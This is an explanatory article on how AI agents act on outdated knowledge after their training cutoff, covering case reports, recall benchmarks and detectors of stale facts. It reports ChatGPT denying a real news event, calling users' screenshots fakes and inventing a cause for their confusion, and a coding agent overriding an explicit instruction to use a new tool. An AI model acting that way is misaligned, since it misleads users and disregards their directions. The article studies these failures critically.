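# Outdated Knowledge in AI Agents That Plan and Act After Their Training Cutoff

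## What a training cutoff does to an agent's knowledge

A large language model produces text from numerical weights that its developer has fitted to a very large body of writing. That writing is plentiful only up to a date called the training cutoff, and nothing that happens later enters the weights. This hardly matters for questions about the Roman Republic, but it matters a good deal for an agent, which is a language model run in a loop where it plans, calls tools and acts on the results. An agent acts on the world as it is today, relying partly on facts that are months or years old.

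Suppose that in October 2026 a physiotherapy practice asks an agent to set up an online booking service with text-message reminders. The agent chooses a web framework and fixes its version number, calculates a monthly budget from the price of a text message, and sets the service to delete patient records after the legally required period. It also drafts a notification to the data-protection authority, addressed to the commissioner by name. The version, price, retention period and name all came from the model's weights, not from the practice. All four were right in the spring, but some may be wrong by October. The agent would probably get no error message, because an old framework version would still install and a letter to a former commissioner would still go out.

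### The cutoff, and the thin months before it

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing supplied in the prompt. It has no dated entries that a developer could update one by one. Further training on newer text is possible, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that it is impractical for very large models and can damage their existing abilities. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model mostly keeps its cutoff until a successor replaces it.

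The cutoffs in the table come from the developers' documentation: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Anthropic's pages also give release dates. The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from a catalogue, *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*. For Gemini, the table uses the model card's date from Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*.

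| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | about 5 months |

These are the gaps at launch, and they grow because models stay in use for a long time. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be at least 14 months old. When Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model whose reliable knowledge ended in February 2025. Newer models have since narrowed the gap, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its latest models. However, older models can remain available alongside them.

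A model's knowledge also becomes sparser as its cutoff date approaches, because people keep writing about a change for years after it happens. If a price changes in May, text gathered in June will contain a few announcements of the new price and years of tutorials, comparison tables and forum answers that give the old one. Cheng and colleagues, as summarised by Pęzik and colleagues, found two more causes: collections of web pages contain a lot of outdated content, and filters fail to remove repeated copies of old documents. As a result, the "effective" cutoff can fall well before the declared one.

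Developers allow for this in different ways. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, five months past its reliable cutoff. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash says that the March 2026 cutoff applies only to some domains, and that the model's knowledge of others may stop at January 2025. It does not name the domains, so developers cannot tell from the card which parts of the model's knowledge may be fourteen months older than the rest. *Temporal Context Injection* (2026), an engineer's article on tianpan.co, recommends telling the model that its cutoff is about two months earlier than the actual date, to account for sparse training data from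 the final months.

Pęzik and colleagues tried to measure where models' knowledge ends by questioning them about the news. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked these by hand, and kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, roughly seven for each week. Each model answered from its weights, and a second model graded the answers from 0 to 2. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average score dropped. The scores of xAI's Grok-4 followed the expected pattern, averaging about 1.7 until late 2024, close to its declared cutoff, and then falling steeply. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05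 afterwards.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early step in Claude Sonnet 4 may reflect separate phases of training, but their own figures give some reason for caution. The model declined 29% of the questions before the step and 47% after it. If a refusal scores zero, the average for the questions it answered is about 1.75 on both sides, so the step may reflect more refusals and little loss of knowledge. At least eleven models from nine developers also have their first drop in the second half of February 2023, which seems likelier to come from the public web data or the questions themselves than from nine separate training schedules. Harder questions cannot explain all of it, though, because Grok-4 shows no drop at that date. Google's Gemma 3 27B declined very few questions before its final cutoff, yet its score still fell from 1.11 to 0.88, so in some models at least, knowledge does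 thin out long before the declared date.

### Where an old fact enters the loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model. It assembles the prompt, runs the tools that the model calls, puts the results back into the prompt and calls the model again, round and round through reasoning, acting and observing, until the task is finished. In the booking example the model writes an installation command, the harness runs it, and the output becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step.

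On each turn, then, the model has only its weights and its prompt. The weights are the obvious source of stale facts, and the framework's version number came from them. But the prompt can contain stale facts too. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, by web search or from a document store, and placing it in the prompt, and that text may itself be out of date. If the agent searches for the price of a text message and the top result is a comparison table from 2023, it replaces a price from this spring with one that is three years old. The search has made the agent's information less accurate, and the wrong price now has a source attached.

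An agent's own earlier observations can also go stale. If an agent reads a price on Monday morning and places the order on Tuesday night, the price may have changed in between. The same can happen with the date. An article on tianpan.co notes that when a harness writes the date into the prompt only once, at the start, the agent is left with yesterday's date if the session runs past midnight. The article recommends a tool that returns the current time whenever the agent calls it.

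These sources are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. A newer model has newer weights, but the 2023 comparison table is still out of date. The agent can correct an outdated price by checking it again just before placing the order, but only if it has marked the price as something that might change. Search helps with outdated weights only if the agent runs one, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with a search tool may not recognise that a question depends on the date when the wording doesn't make this clear. Even with a current page in the prompt, some answers still follow the weights.

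### Stale answers and fabrications

A stale answer was once true but no longer is when the agent gives it or acts on it, whereas a fabrication was never true. Pęzik and colleagues use the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died, which was on 21 March 2025. A model that answers that Foreman is still alive has given a stale answer, while one that names a day in 2023 has fabricated the date. They acknowledge that their automatic grader might score the stale answer highly because it sounds reasonable.

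Agents both fabricate facts and repeat stale ones, but the usual ways of catching a fabrication work poorly on a stale fact. A made-up function name raises an error the first time the program calls it, and a search for an invented court case finds nothing. A stale fact has real documents behind it. An outdated function may run for another year with a warning that nobody reads, and a search may well find pages that confirm an old price. Asking the model the same question ten times doesn't help much either, because the old answer is firmly encoded in its weights and the model will tend to repeat it.

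The same researchers give a medical example of such an answer. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model answered from higher American thresholds and expressed no doubt about whether they were current. In February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff, the European Union had set its own limit at exactly 15 micrograms. The example is a little less clear-cut than they suggest, because American and European limits are separate rules, and the new limit makes the answer outdated only for workers in the EU. The missing warning matters more, because without it a reader would have had no reason to check further.

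### How fast facts change

How much a cutoff matters depends on what the agent needs to recall. Some facts never change, such as the melting point of lead or the winner of the 2021 Grand National. Holders of public office, statutory retention periods, workplace exposure limits and companies' registered addresses change over years. Prices, current software versions and the names of products on sale change within weeks or months.

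The AI industry's own products are among the fastest to change. Google DeepMind's index dates the model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. All four dates fall after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, so an agent built on that model and told to use Google's newest Flash model would most likely name an older one than any of these. By 8 October Google had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, meaning it advises developers to stop using it. Requests that still name it go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a program with the old name in it keeps running, but on a different model from the one its author chose. Prices change about as quickly. Fable 5.1 came out in September at $10 per million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill) and $50 per million of output, and within three months its successor cost $8 and $40, according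 to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The wording of a fact can move it from one group to another. The price of the newest Fable model changes often, but the price of Fable 5.1 on its release day doesn't change, because it is tied to a date. Nearly all the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues concern dated events, so they show which events are missing from a model's weights, but not how many of the facts in the weights have since gone out of date. For an agent, outdated facts are usually the more pressing problem.

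Slow-changing facts may be the most awkward for an agent. Most people would think to check a price, but nobody checks the name of a commissioner who has held the post for six years. The name very probably won't change in any given five months, so it seems permanent, and the occasional error gets through. The chance per unit of time that such a fact will change, its hazard rate, is low but not zero, and the risk of a change adds up over the year or two that a model stays in service.

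### What the date can and cannot tell a model

A language model has no clock. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025), a developer's post, reports tests in which Google's Gemini could not give the date when a program called it directly, but used the right date once the prompt contained it. Supplying the date is easy, so from here on we assume the agent has it.

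A model that knows the current date and its training cutoff can calculate how much time has passed between them. For an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra in the middle of October 2026, the gap is five and a half months. Any, all or none of the framework, the text-message price, the retention period and the commissioner may have changed in that time, and the date alone doesn't show which. It does give the agent reason to doubt what it learned in training, more about the price than about the commissioner. To find out what has changed, the agent needs a document written after the change, such as a release note, a price list or an official gazette.

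The subtraction can go wrong because models often misstate their own cutoffs. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI declares. Although an early estimate should make a model more cautious, GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff and attempted the rest. No single cutoff date would be right for a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose knowledge ends at different times in different domains.

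Developers can instead tell a model what has changed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. According to the passage, Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, and the passage includes the sentence "Claude knows about them only from this notice." This works for one episode that Anthropic could expect users to ask about, but nobody can write such a notice for every library, tariff and office holder that an agent might come across. Notices also go out of date. The version that Willison quoted on 9 August could not cover the release of Fable 5.1 three weeks later.

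## Reported failures with news, laws, prices and software tools

Most public reports of AI systems relying on outdated facts concern chatbots that gave a wrong answer. Reports of agents acting on such facts seem much rarer, and the clearest example comes from a software company's own tests. The chatbot cases are still relevant because agents run on the same models, often use similar search tools, and usually carry a wrong answer into their next step.

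### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." It attributed any confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also rejected the premise of the question and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

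Barrett asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, what had gone wrong. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus points out that reputable news organisations had already reported the raid, and that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. ChatGPT's denial was out of date, since it would have been true the day before, but ChatGPT made up its explanation of how the user had become confused.

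Reports differ on how long the failure lasted. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later and found the problem apparently patched by OpenAI. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT denied the capture for most of the day, dismissed even users' screenshots of the news as fakes, and answered correctly about 24 hours later. On 5 January, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism repeated Wired's question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Yet in a test published by 5 January, the Indian news site Republic World (2026) found that ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculation, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument with ChatGPT over Maduro from as late as April. One blogger's transcript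 is weak evidence, but together with the Republic World test it makes a single, complete patch on 3 January look unlikely.

### Frozen weights or a missed search

Marcus blames the model, arguing that language models are stuck at the time of their training and that everything developers add to them is more or less unreliable. He says companies employ large numbers of people to correct each new failure by hand, but the next event produces another. Wired took a similar view and called the wrong answers expected behaviour.

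The Tow Center disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, but its answer changed between 3 and 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in that time, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in search triggering, the system's decision whether to search or answer from memory. Searching costs money and takes time, so providers use automatic routing to decide which questions need it, but they don't disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that the question received less computing power and an answer possibly based on old data. The article calls the failure a product defect because these companies advertise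 live search.

CJR explains the immediate cause better. The same weights could produce a right answer once a search supplied the news, so old weights alone don't explain the wrong one. But the system needed a search only because the weights were old, and Marcus already counts search among the unreliable additions. Their main disagreement is over whether developers can make the system search reliably when it needs to or will have to fix it event by event, and one event isn't enough evidence to decide.

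Neither explanation fully accounts for the denial. The model's knowledge ended more than a year earlier, so it had no grounds for saying that something didn't happen that morning. It could have replied that it had no information. Instead, it treated a report that the world had changed as a mistaken claim about an unchanged world, confusing what logicians call update with revision.

### Office holders and product names

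For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Between 28 and 30 May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor, a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, and that Jens Stoltenberg still led NATO. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result instead of the one from May 2025.

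In some of these errors, the system had evidently retrieved the current fact but still answered from the old one. Copilot named Francis as pope in an answer that cited a Wikipedia page and gave the date of his death. Gemini, in an answer to Radio France, treated Donald Trump's second term as a mere possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

In another case, the retrieved page itself was out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

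The journalist Amanda Caswell tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with five questions in *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (Tom's Guide, September 2026).

| Question | Correct answer | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest iPhone | iPhone 18 Pro, 18 Pro Max and Duo | Right | iPhone 17 series | Right |
| Newest flagship Claude model | Fable 5.1 | Right | Opus 5 | Opus 5 and Mythos 5 |
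| Winner of the 2026 World Cup | Spain | Right | Right | Right |
| Main new Siri feature in iOS 27 | Siri AI | Right | Right | Right |
| Whether Google Home works with other companies' AI | Yes | Right | Unaware of it | Right |

Caswell had enabled search for Claude, but the article doesn't record which answers used it. Some must have drawn on outside text, because Spain won the World Cup in July and no Claude model on sale in September had training data from later than June. Claude's answer about its maker's products mentioned Fable 5.1, which was a few weeks old at most, but still named Opus 5 as the newest flagship available to the public.

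Caswell suggests that all three chatbots named the World Cup winner correctly because that news was less recent. The wording of the questions may matter more. Claude was right on the two questions that mention something new, the 2026 tournament and iOS 27. A model trained before the 2026 final has not learned who won, so it has good reason to search. But it has learned an answer to "What is the newest iPhone?", and nothing in the wording indicates that the answer is out of date. Claude got that question and the two others like it wrong. Five questions are too few to establish the pattern, and ChatGPT got all of them right, but Pęzik and colleagues warn about this weakness in models with search tools.

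Nobody in this test acted on the answers, but an agent that relied on Claude's reply to order the newest iPhone would probably have bought last year's. Tom's Guide didn't ask about prices. An outdated price would be harder to spot because it has no model number to indicate its age.

### Medical guidance

Medicine allows cleaner tests, because guidelines have publication dates and experts can compare an answer with the old and new versions. In 2024 the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guidelines on chronic hepatitis B. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days later on five patient cases, which the researchers wrote so that the two versions called for different treatment. Seven physicians judged the answers. GPT-4's recommendations agreed 51% with the new guidelines when it worked from memory alone,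 and 91% when the prompt included them. GPT-4 could not have learned of the change in training, so the first result fits Marcus's reading well, although five cases are very few.

Models don't always fully use updated information when they are given it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated guideline evidence and checked whether their recommendations reflected it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. The strongest model still had a gap of about 20 percentage points.

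*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) is a larger study, but its results are harder to interpret. It collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews clinical evidence, had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, Cochrane had concluded that they may reduce the risk. Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" without retrieval, and they gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions.

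Those figures are less bad than they sound, because a model that picked one of three verdicts at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, mostly by small margins, but two did the reverse, one of them by the largest margin of all. The models' written explanations are stronger evidence of outdated knowledge, because many cited reviews that were a decade old. But Cochrane had made the great majority of the changes before the models' cutoffs in 2023, so the models could have learned the new conclusions. The more likely problem is that the older reviews had had longer to spread across the web, a pattern Vladika and colleagues found in the training data of one model, OLMo 2.

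Models don't always favor old guidance. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) compares questions about current guidelines with questions about the versions they replaced. Accuracy on the replaced versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the questions named a past year and asked what the guideline said then. A model that can't state a 2015 guideline when asked might still include parts of it in a recommendation today.

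Outdated medical answers can also be hard for a reader to catch. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a study of neurology questions, reports an answer that referred to a 2010 brain-death protocol no longer consistent with American guidance. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with cancer care, explains that such an answer may go unnoticed because the model can support an old recommendation with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard. All these studies graded written answers, so they don't show that any patient was harmed.

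### Repealed law in court filings

People have relied on outdated AI answers in legal cases. Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. One version lists 1,352 cases. Of its 50 most recent entries, dated 4 to 17 November 2025, two are labelled "Outdated Advice" because they involved repealed law. In one, *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a federal court in Colorado fined a lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs. The other came before an administrative tribunal in Quebec and involved a claimant without a lawyer.

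Neither case is purely an example of outdated knowledge. The Colorado filing also contained four invented citations and four misrepresented ones, so the penalty can't be attributed to the repealed law. The labels don't show when the law changed, which model supplied it or whether search was on. The repeal may have come long before the model's cutoff, in which case the cause would resemble that of the old Cochrane verdicts.

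By contrast, 39 of the 50 entries are labeled "Fabricated". Charlotin's database is meant to track hallucinations, typically fake citations, and opposing lawyers can expose a fake case far more easily than a repealed statute, whose text is real. The counts are therefore not evidence that chatbots invent law about twenty times as often as they cite repealed law.

Some errors about changed laws come from misinterpreting current information rather than from outdated knowledge. Gemini told the BBC that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the new British rule banned only their sale and supply. Gemini already had the news, so a more recent training cutoff wouldn't have helped.

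### Retired command-line tools

*Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs*, a Microsoft post of 16 June 2026, describes the clearest case of an agent acting on old knowledge. Its author, Waldek Mastykarz, studies how well coding agents work with Microsoft's products. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people operate by typing commands, and an SDK is a kit for building software on someone else's platform. Microsoft's SharePoint Framework, which developers use to extend SharePoint, had long relied on a generator called Yeoman to create a new project's starting files. The team had built a CLI to replace Yeoman and wanted to know whether agents would use the new tool before releasing it widely.

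An agent asked to start a project wrote the Yeoman command from memory and moved on. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and went back to Yeoman. In one evaluation, the model's recorded reasoning included the possibility that a standalone tool had been released, but it found too little evidence to confirm this and chose the established tool.

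Mastykarz blames the same imbalance in training text that favours old prices over new ones. The old tool had ten more years to accumulate text, and a model is more confident about tools that appear more often in its training data. He argues that generic names make the problem worse. A model can distinguish Vite from webpack, an older tool for similar work, because the names are distinctive, but it interprets "the new SDK" as whichever SDK is most common in its training data.

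This is a vendor's explanation, and the post supports it with anecdotes. It doesn't name the model, give the number of runs or compare tools with more and less documentation. The main example may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model's training data contained nothing about the new CLI because the team hadn't yet released it widely. The limited release also means that the old generator was hardly obsolete on the day of the test, so the case is better seen as showing how an agent could make an outdated choice than as an example of one. If Mastykarz is right about the volume of documentation, agents will go on choosing Yeoman even after developers train models on documentation for both tools. Researchers who measure how often models write outdated code could test that better than one company with one tool.

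Mastykarz's main remedy is an instruction file or extension that gives the agent the exact new command and marks the old one as deprecated. He writes that text in the prompt overrides training data, but in his own test the agent disregarded a direct instruction. The exact command may succeed where a vague name failed, but the post gives no before-and-after figures to show this, and Microsoft is building such extensions itself. Mastykarz also mentions a separate problem with npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, which can give an agent an old version without warning even when the model's information about the right version is correct.

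The SharePoint test is consistent with both sides of the argument over Maduro. The agent's knowledge was old, as Marcus would expect, and it looked nothing up, as CJR would expect. But the testers had told the agent about the new tool, much as users had sent ChatGPT screenshots of the news, and neither system used the information it was given.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about Maduro on 3 January or how many got the right answer. Charlotin counts rulings, and he notes that there must be more filings with false AI material. The broadcasters' study does have a total of 2,709 answers to its core questions, and 20% of them had significant accuracy problems, but these include altered quotations and misread sources as well as outdated facts. The broadcasters call outdated information one of the most common problems but don't count it separately.

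To measure a failure rate, researchers have to choose the questions before they see any answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. Auditors can use the same approach to measure how often assistants search, which nobody can infer from a few screenshots.

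Bizarre failures are also more likely to be reported. A chatbot that denies the capture of a president makes headlines around the world, partly because readers already know the truth. An agent that sets a data retention period using last year's law attracts no press coverage, and the firm that uses it may not discover the error for years. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to which kinds of fact most often mislead agents, and they probably underrepresent facts that change slowly.

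Finally, the products change too quickly for anyone to repeat most of these tests. The model, routing rules and search tool behind "ChatGPT" can all change without notice, so a correct answer today doesn't show that an earlier report of a wrong answer was false. The changes don't always improve the answers. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares answers to twelve clinical scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the new answers were further from the guidelines than the old ones.

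## Recall tests, and whether a model can tell that its fact is old

A recall test removes the search tools and routing rules that make a chatbot's behaviour hard to reproduce. Researchers give a fixed list of questions to a model with a known cutoff, have it answer from its weights alone, and grade the answers against a dated record. This gives them a rate of stale answers, which the case reports couldn't provide. They can also test whether a model's confidence or internal state gives any sign that an answer is stale. This matters more for agents, which could use such a sign to decide when to look something up.

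### From a timeline to a grade

Many recall tests start from a timeline of who held a post and when. The football club Paris Saint-Germain is a typical entry. Thomas Tuchel coached it until December 2020, Mauricio Pochettino until July 2022 and Christophe Galtier until July 2023, when Luis Enrique took over. The training data of Meta's Llama 2 ends in September 2022, early in Galtier's only season. Researchers ask the model who coaches the club in 2026, and a program looks for its answer in the timeline.

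| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Luis Enrique | Current |
| Christophe Galtier | Stale, but true at the model's cutoff |
| Mauricio Pochettino or Thomas Tuchel | Stale, and already out of date at the cutoff |
| Anyone who never held the post | Fabricated |

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report that Llama 2 answered "Tuchel". Tuchel had already been replaced twice when the training data ended, so the cutoff alone can't explain the mistake. The training data presumably covered both successors, but much more of it was about Tuchel. The old Cochrane verdicts probably persisted for the same reason.

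Grading by program can misjudge answers. The matching rule of Elbadry and colleagues treats an ambiguous name as no match, so it may count some real former holders as fabrications. Answer keys also go out of date, and a test with an old key marks a model wrong for giving the current answer. Jiang, Chang and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined this problem in five popular factuality tests. Elbadry and colleagues avoid it by putting a year in every question and basing their key on Wikidata, a public database with dated entries, as it stood on 27 April 2026.

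Earlier tests relied on regular upkeep. FreshQA (2023) has 600 hand-written questions whose answers its makers keep updating, and DyKnow (2024) compares models' answers with the current state of Wikidata. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) generates the questions themselves from databases that record dates.

*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into three groups. Stable facts haven't changed since the model's cutoff. Evolved facts have changed, and the model could have learned an earlier version; an agent's stale answers come from these. Uncharted facts are entirely new.

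### Models that know the new fact and give the old one

Several recent tests find that models often give an outdated answer even though they have learned the current one. The largest, *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), covers Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Every postal address lost its district, and most also got a new ward or province. The test has 7,995 questions drawn from the official conversion table, and it also stores the old answer to each question whose answer the reform changed. Places that the reform didn't change serve as a control, because a wrong answer about them rarely comes from outdated knowledge.

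Researchers asked 67 models, many of them current, which province an old address is now in. To find out which models knew that the provinces had been reorganised, they began the question with "After the 2025 reorganisation". At least 20 models then named the new province for half or more of the addresses. Without that opening, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. The share of answers that named only the old province ranged from 14% to 100% across models. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, some models got every address right.

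The plain question isn't entirely fair, because it gives the full old address, including a province that may no longer exist. A model could take that as a sign that the user is thinking of the old map. Phan and Nguyen ran another version without the province, but it still named the old district, which weakens the hint without removing it. However, an agent would meet the same kind of hint in a customer file from 2024, which is full of old addresses and has nothing to indicate that they need converting.

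Agents usually get the date from the system prompt, but this did not reliably prevent outdated answers in tests by Phan and Nguyen. With the current date there and step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province for 68% to 100% of 80 test addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never named only the old province. The researchers added these single runs after their main results, and they changed both the reasoning setting and the position of the date, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, the results suggest that developers can't assume a model will use a date supplied in the system prompt.

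Some models had learned only part of the change. GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5, Muse-Glimmer and DeepSeek's model gave the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards whose province had changed, but gave the new ward for at most 4% of the renamed ones. An agent that used this knowledge to rewrite a delivery address would combine a current province with a ward that no longer exists.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for the same pattern in four older models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new names. They kept only the cases where the model could produce the new name when the question included a suitable date. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, including the date switched the more likely name from the old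 one to the new one. Putting a one-line date before the question restored the new name in 61% to 81% of these switched cases.

This is a much lower rate than in Vietnam, but the tests are very different. Hossain and colleagues compared two names that they supplied, and did not have the models write an answer. Most of the name changes they tested were also years old by the time of training, so text using the new names had time to accumulate. The Vietnamese reform was recent and replaced names that people had used for decades.

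Recall also depends on the form of the answer. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) summarises evolveQA, a 2025 test with questions from dated reports by the World Health Organization and the cloud providers AWS and Azure. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often wrote an outdated answer even when they could pick the current one from a list. Agents write commands, letters and configuration files and rarely choose from a list, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well they recall current facts in their work.

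A dated question or some reasoning may be enough to bring out the current version of a fact, but only if the fact changed before the cutoff. If it changed afterwards, no wording can help, and the agent has to look it up. The agent can't tell from its answer which case applies, so it needs some other warning that the fact may be old.

### Confidence as a warning

A model's own uncertainty is the obvious candidate for a sign that its fact is old. Some retrieval systems already search when the model seems unsure and otherwise answer from memory. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over those tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, low when nearly all of it goes to one name, and high when it is spread across a dozen names.

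Entropy is unlikely to reveal much about whether a model's fact is out of date. Suppose two governors take office on the same day, with equal press coverage, and a model's training data ends a year later. One resigns a week after the data ends, and the other serves for another five years. The resignation isn't in the training data, so the model will be as confident about the governor who resigned as about the one who stayed. Its confidence may still reflect how often governors usually change.

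Elbadry and colleagues tested this with 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The questions ask about years from 2010 to 2026. Six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 answered without tools. The researchers then took the questions about years after a model's cutoff and tried to separate those whose correct answer had changed since the cutoff from those whose answer had not.

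Each detector was evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question whose answer has changed than to a randomly chosen question whose answer hasn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Eleven detectors that weren't trained to find changed facts had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. Most measure the model's confidence, for example by the probability of the words it chose or by whether ten repeated answers agree in meaning. Others use the model's internal state to look for signs of truth or uncertainty. The researchers also trained their own detector, a linear probe, on labelled examples of changed and unchanged facts. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. Training sets the probe's weights and doesn't alter the model. On facts it hadn't seen,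 the probe had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95.

| Model | Cutoff | Answers already outdated at cutoff | Share passing an entropy filter | AUROC of token entropy | AUROC of trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sept 2022 | 190 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | Sept 2023 | 58 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 76 | 37% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 72% | 0.47 | 0.85 |
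| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 53% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 68% | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The entropy filter in the table flags an answer when its entropy is above the 80th percentile. It missed 55% of the stale answers on average, and 31% of the stale answers had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods based on confidence or correctness can't detect outdated facts "by construction".

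The paper's own figures don't support quite so strong a claim. It doesn't specify whether the 80th percentile was set using all the answers or only the correct ones, but in either case a useless filter would let 80% of the stale answers through, so a rate of 55% is better than chance. The 31% figure is also better than chance, because a measure with no information would put half the stale answers below the typical correct one. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for fabrications, so the model was noticeably less confident in its stale answers than in its correct ones.

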